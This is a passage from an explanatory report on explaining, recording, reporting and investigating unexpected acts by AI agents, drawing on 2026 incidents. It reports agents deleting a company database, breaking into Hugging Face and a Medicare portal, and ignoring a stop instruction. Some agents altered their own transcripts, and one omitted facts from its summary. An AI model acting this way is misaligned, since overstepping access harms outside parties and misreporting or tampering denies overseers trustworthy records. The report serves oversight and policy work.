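All these rights assume that someone made a decision about a particular person. Most unexpected acts by AI agents have not been decisions of that kind. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made no decision about the people who had hired cars from the company's clients. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems weren't assessing its users. Even the traveller whose booking agent chose the wrong date would struggle to claim these rights, because travel booking isn't in Annex III, and a court might not consider a mistaken booking as significant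 as a refusal of credit.

Some people affected by a decision can ask about their data. Suppose an AI agent deletes the customer records of a car-hire firm in Spain. Under the GDPR, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach, even if nobody stole it. If the breach is likely to put customers at high risk, the firm must tell them what kind of breach it was, what consequences to expect and what it is doing about them. Any customer can also ask what data the firm still holds about them, but the firm doesn't have to explain why the agent deleted the records.

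People can also complain to an authority with more power to investigate. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from the firm. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the body that supervises AI products, whether or not the system made a decision about them. But a system can behave unexpectedly without breaching the Act, and the complainant has no right to an explanation of what it did. Someone who sues may obtain more through the disclosure of evidence, but only if they have a legal claim to bring.

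Public bodies owe the public more information than companies do. Many countries have freedom of information laws, under which people can request official records without showing that an incident harmed them. An Australian could ask for the government's documents about the agent that broke into one of its websites in June 2026. The government could withhold some of them, for example to protect its security. The law covers only documents, so the government wouldn't have to work out why the agent broke in.

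A public body that uses an AI system may have to justify the result. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness demands it. In 1993, for example, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to give prisoners serving mandatory life sentences reasons for the minimum terms he had set. These duties mostly help the person whose case the body decided. Everyone else has to rely on published information. UK government departments, for example, must publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools they use, but these explain what a tool is for and how it generally works, not what it did in a particular case.

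A freedom of information request for the transcript of an agent's run might succeed if the department has a copy or a contractor holds one on its behalf. If only the developer has a copy, and keeps it for its own purposes, the department can truthfully reply that it doesn't hold the information.

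## What can be required so that unforeseen decisions can be explained later?

A right to an explanation doesn't help if the only transcript is gone, or if the developer retired the model before anyone noticed what it had done. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies have therefore proposed measures that apply before anything goes wrong. Some limit what a system may decide, some preserve evidence, and others make people more likely to notice unexpected acts and investigate them properly.

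### Leaving less for the agent to decide

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 only had to find figures on public spending on medicines. Live Science notes that an agent researching public information may not need unrestricted internet access. If the OpenAI agent had worked from a stored copy of public web pages, it might still have picked strange figures, but it could not have entered a government system.

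Limits on access make agents less useful. A booking agent that can search only three airlines may miss the Porto fare, and someone has to consider every request for an exception. AI companies seem to have chosen usefulness over such limits for their internal agents. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that these agents often have permissions comparable to human employees' and knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee their actions.

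The evidence for tighter limits comes from individual failures rather than controlled comparisons. Narrower access would probably have prevented both the deletion at PocketOS and the Kiro outage at Amazon, even though nobody had predicted either. A missing permission is a firmer limit than a written instruction, which the model has to interpret. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times even though Anthropic had told it to stop before the final submission.

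Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have been sceptical of claims that AI will escape human control, now concede that companies have adopted basic controls less well than the two expected. The Indian Express reports that they want companies to be liable for failing to follow basic safety rules, including during internal tests, so that companies have a reason to pay for the controls.

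### Asking a person first

Human approval makes most sense for acts that nobody can undo, such as a non-refundable payment or a permanent deletion. It takes time and uses up people's attention. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission.

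These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, because a good agent makes mostly sensible requests and many drug warnings don't matter for the particular patient. A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues is better evidence because it compared clinicians' responses to different numbers of reminders. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. At that rate, five extra reminders would reduce the likelihood to about a sixth of its original level (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A company that asks for approval at all 300 steps of a run may therefore get less protection than one that asks only at the two steps nobody can undo.

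A step can also look harmless on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. For example, an approver who sees only "Send this email?" doesn't know that the agent copied the attachment from a confidential folder an hour earlier. The approver needs an account of the earlier steps, and it should come from the surrounding software's records because an agent's own account can omit important facts. The agent that spent somebody else's test cryptocurrency left the source of the money out of its summary.

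### Models that people can read

For some decisions, the company can avoid using an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model itself. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age, income and past offences, she found that a well-made readable model often performs about as well as an opaque one.

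In one of her examples, a readable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Rudin's team also entered a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked for explanations of opaque models. The team submitted a readable credit model instead, with similar accuracy. The bank that refused the plumber could have printed such a model and shown him the line that counted against him.

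Whether a readable model does as well has to be tested for each task, and finding a good one takes expert time. If the bank's readable model misjudged an extra 1 per cent of 10,000 applicants a year, 100 more people would get the wrong decision, even though each decision could be clearly explained. A readable model also shows what its rule is, but not whether the rule is fair or why the data supported it. The plumber could read the penalty for recent movers but would still need someone to study the data behind it.

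Rudin's argument applies only partly to the booking agent. Nobody has a readable model that can browse websites and plan a trip as well as a language model can. But the company can let the language model propose a booking and have a short ordinary program check the dates, the price and the refund terms before any payment. The company could then easily state why the payment went through, even though the proposal would remain hard to explain.

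### What a record has to contain

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store what its sensors detected and what state it was in. Uber's test car had something similar, and investigators could reconstruct its last seconds because of it. An AI agent needs a different list. To run one decision of the booking agent again, an investigator would need:

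- the exact version of the model, with all its numbers, and not just the product's name
- everything the model had in front of it, including the company's instructions, its memory files and any summary that had replaced older text
- the settings, including the number that started the random draw
- the tools on offer, and the full result of every action, such as the whole list of fares rather than the one it chose
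- messages from other agents and from people
- the time of each action

If a person approved a payment, the record should show what was on their screen and how long they looked at it. Even with a complete record, rerunning the system may not reproduce the original run exactly, because rounding can differ between runs.

The Hugging Face investigators lacked two items on this list, since their transcripts had no timestamps and they could not use the main model. They also found that agents had altered some of the transcripts, so the record has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to. METR argued on 6 October 2026 that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

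Storing text is cheap for a large company. A company that handles a million runs a day, each a million word fragments long at about four bytes per fragment, would produce 4 terabytes a day, or about 730 terabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $15,000 a month. Images and copies of web pages would cost more. Privacy is a bigger problem, since the transcript of an assistant that tidies a family's laptop may contain their letters and medical bills. European data-protection law allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them, which conflicts with keeping everything in case something turns out to have gone wrong.

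The engineering body IEEE's 7001 standard, published in 2022, grades transparency from level 0 to level 5, with separate grades for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. For users, level 3 requires a way to ask the system why it just did something, and level 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in another situation. A buyer can specify a level in a contract. The standard defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of behaviour. But a language model will answer both questions fluently whether or not its answers reflect the real reasons, and nobody can yet certify that those answers meet the definition.

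The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After the 2026 reform, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The logs must serve purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what they must contain, so a log could comply without holding enough information for a replay. The logging requirements would not cover most coding and booking agents, because they aren't high-risk systems.

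### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

Even a perfect record is no help in explaining a decision until somebody examines it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, released on 23 November 2026. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal before dawn on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

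OpenAI noticed the incident in August, during a review of billions of agent runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 11 August, and the Australian documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. The one-day difference may be due to time zones. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for public reports of security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the total delay at 84 days.

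For about the first 54 days of that delay, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. For about 30 more, it knew but told nobody in the Australian government, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and gave up that defence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

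The government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September but rated the incident "low" in impact, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A rule that only requires companies to report would not have fixed any of this, because whoever receives the report must also be ready to act on it.

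### How long the other cases took

Other incidents in 2026 also went unnoticed for weeks. Two further cases are known mainly from later disclosures, so the disclosure dates give only an upper limit on how long they went unnoticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) describes a group of OpenAI agents that had to share local files in April, one of which put the files on the public internet.

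| Incident | Date of the act | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 11 days from the start |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Test cryptocurrency (OpenAI) | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By 9 October | At most about five months |
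| Files put online (OpenAI) | April | By 16 September | At most five and a half months |

The table probably understates the usual delay, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. The shortest delay was also in the case where the victim noticed the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in because the Hugging Face affair had led it to search old runs. The records already existed, so a search in June might have found the break-in.

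Sometimes outsiders discover what an AI system has done. In September, researchers outside OpenAI reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

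These delays matter for how long companies should keep records. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the evidence in the Medicare, murder tip and cryptocurrency cases would have been gone before anyone knew to look. The six months required by the AI Act would have been enough for every case in the table, though only narrowly for the last two.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) point out in *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that the law also protects employees who report critical safety risks, but that lawmakers had removed several testing requirements from it.

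SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither the Medicare break-in nor the false tip injured anyone, so the law would probably not have required a report of either. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, which keeps them from the people affected by an incident.

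The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 if someone has died. This duty has in effect moved to December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web observes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

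All these deadlines start when the company finds out. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have cut the total delay from 84 days to about 69. To shorten the 54 days before the company found out, a rule would have to require companies to search their agents' transcripts at set intervals. Without such a rule, a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a slight incentive not to look.

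OpenAI's voluntary system, announced on 16 September 2026, lets any employee flag an incident. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no timetable. Incidents that affect outsiders count as complex, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. These cases need more care because publishing an unrepaired flaw invites others to use it, but the people whose systems an agent entered have the most urgent need to know, and they can be warned privately before a public report is ready.

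An early notice to the affected organisation could be a short list of what the agent did, when, and which systems it touched, with a statement that nobody yet knows why. OpenAI spent its 30 days checking facts, some of which Services Australia could have checked faster from its own logs.

American policy moved quickly in the autumn of 2026 but had not yet become law. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. Australia's government plans a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

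### Who should investigate?

A company's report of an incident describes what happened but doesn't explain why. In July 2026, METR called for inquiries into root causes, led or at least closely reviewed by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these inquiries should establish, among other things, what drove the behaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether the agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

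To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have the developer retrain a model without some of the data. Although the six-day inquiry at OpenAI had little of this access, it corrected the company's first account of the agents' motive. Outsiders have also tested preventive measures. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new weaknesses, as a similar exercise at Anthropic had in March.

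Supporters of standing investigators often point to air-accident investigations. Under an international convention, these investigations must be run by an independent body, and their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the NTSB lets the aircraft's manufacturer supply experts, but the board writes the conclusions. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a claim for damages, though the facts remain available to both sides.

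The comparison with aircraft crashes has limits. A crash is obvious, whereas the visa applications could have gone unnoticed indefinitely. Officials can also secure an aircraft's wreckage, but the developer of an AI system holds the model, the transcripts and the tools for reading them. AI investigators do have one advantage over crash investigators, because they can rerun a decision hundreds of times.

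Developers first object that an investigator who can run an unreleased model and search its training data could leak very valuable secrets or lose them to a thief. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive data, but some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle. The risk of leaks or theft is a good reason to have investigators work on the company's premises and computers, as they did at OpenAI, but a weaker reason to keep them out, since the company already trusts many employees and contractors with the same material.

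The cost of any one inquiry is less of a problem than the number of inquiries. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and its survey of major developers in May had already documented 44 incidents. One team spending three months on each would need 11 years. METR therefore wants deep investigations only of the worst cases, with narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. It has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for this and much other work, so it can afford a few teams. But an investigator that depends on donations and companies' goodwill is less secure than a public body with its own budget.

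The hardest objection to answer is that scrutiny discourages honesty. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government itself and got a lot of bad publicity, while a competitor that never searched its transcripts got none. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Regulators could similarly waive fines for AI companies that report promptly. The companies should still have to pay compensation, because a firm that lost its database has suffered the same loss whether or not the developer reported it. Mandatory reporting would also help honest companies, because their competitors would have to report too, provided that somebody checks for unreported incidents.

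One way to check is to embed outside evaluators in the company permanently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator might have seen the warning at OpenAI on 27 June and asked why the tests were continuing. But an evaluator who depends on the company for a desk and a login may come to share its assumptions, and a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement.

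Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each of the largest developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of certain grave harms. Developers would also have to report major safety incidents. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects, so its effect on disclosure would depend on how broadly the final text defined an incident. In California, State Senator Josh Becker has proposed independent verification of developers' safety work. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't always know why it does what it does."

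### Justifying the process instead of the decision

With these measures in place, a developer that can't explain an agent's decision can still explain why it gave the agent a payment card, how it chose the spending limit, what its tests found, which actions needed approval, how soon it noticed the mistake and what it has changed since. *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock, 2022) compares this with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case in which a woman sued over a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer had to run a safe bottling process, but it didn't have to predict what snails would do.

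With this kind of explanation, the people who made the choices can give their actual reasons, and others can check those reasons against dated documents. Outsiders can also test a company's claims about its system without seeing all of it. Snoswell and colleagues describe a case against the hotel-booking company Trivago, in which the Australian competition regulator's expert lacked full access to the ranking algorithm but could still show that it didn't behave as the company had advertised. The court fined Trivago 44.7 million Australian dollars in 2022.

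But a process may have little effect in practice. Amazon's two-person approval rule, for example, had never applied to Kiro. Companies also write much of the standard they are judged by. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that if only the organisations building a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks. This is the best argument for giving investigators their own access, because regulators would otherwise have to judge a developer's precautions by the developer's own account of what was possible.

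No investigator can work out from an account of the process alone why the traveller's trip went wrong, because the same account fits every decision the process allows. She may still reasonably accept that account if the company refunds her and adds a check on dates. A mistaken booking doesn't reflect on her, and she mostly needs her money back and some assurance that it won't happen again.

The plumber is in a different position, because the refusal is a judgement about him. Unless he knows which facts counted against him, he can't correct an error or decide whether to wait four months and apply again. A defendant whom a judge keeps in prison based on a risk score has an even stronger claim to reasons. For decisions like these, the company or court must also justify its choice of system. If a readable model would have done about as well, a bank that used an opaque one can't excuse its failure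 to give reasons by pointing to careful tests and complete logs.
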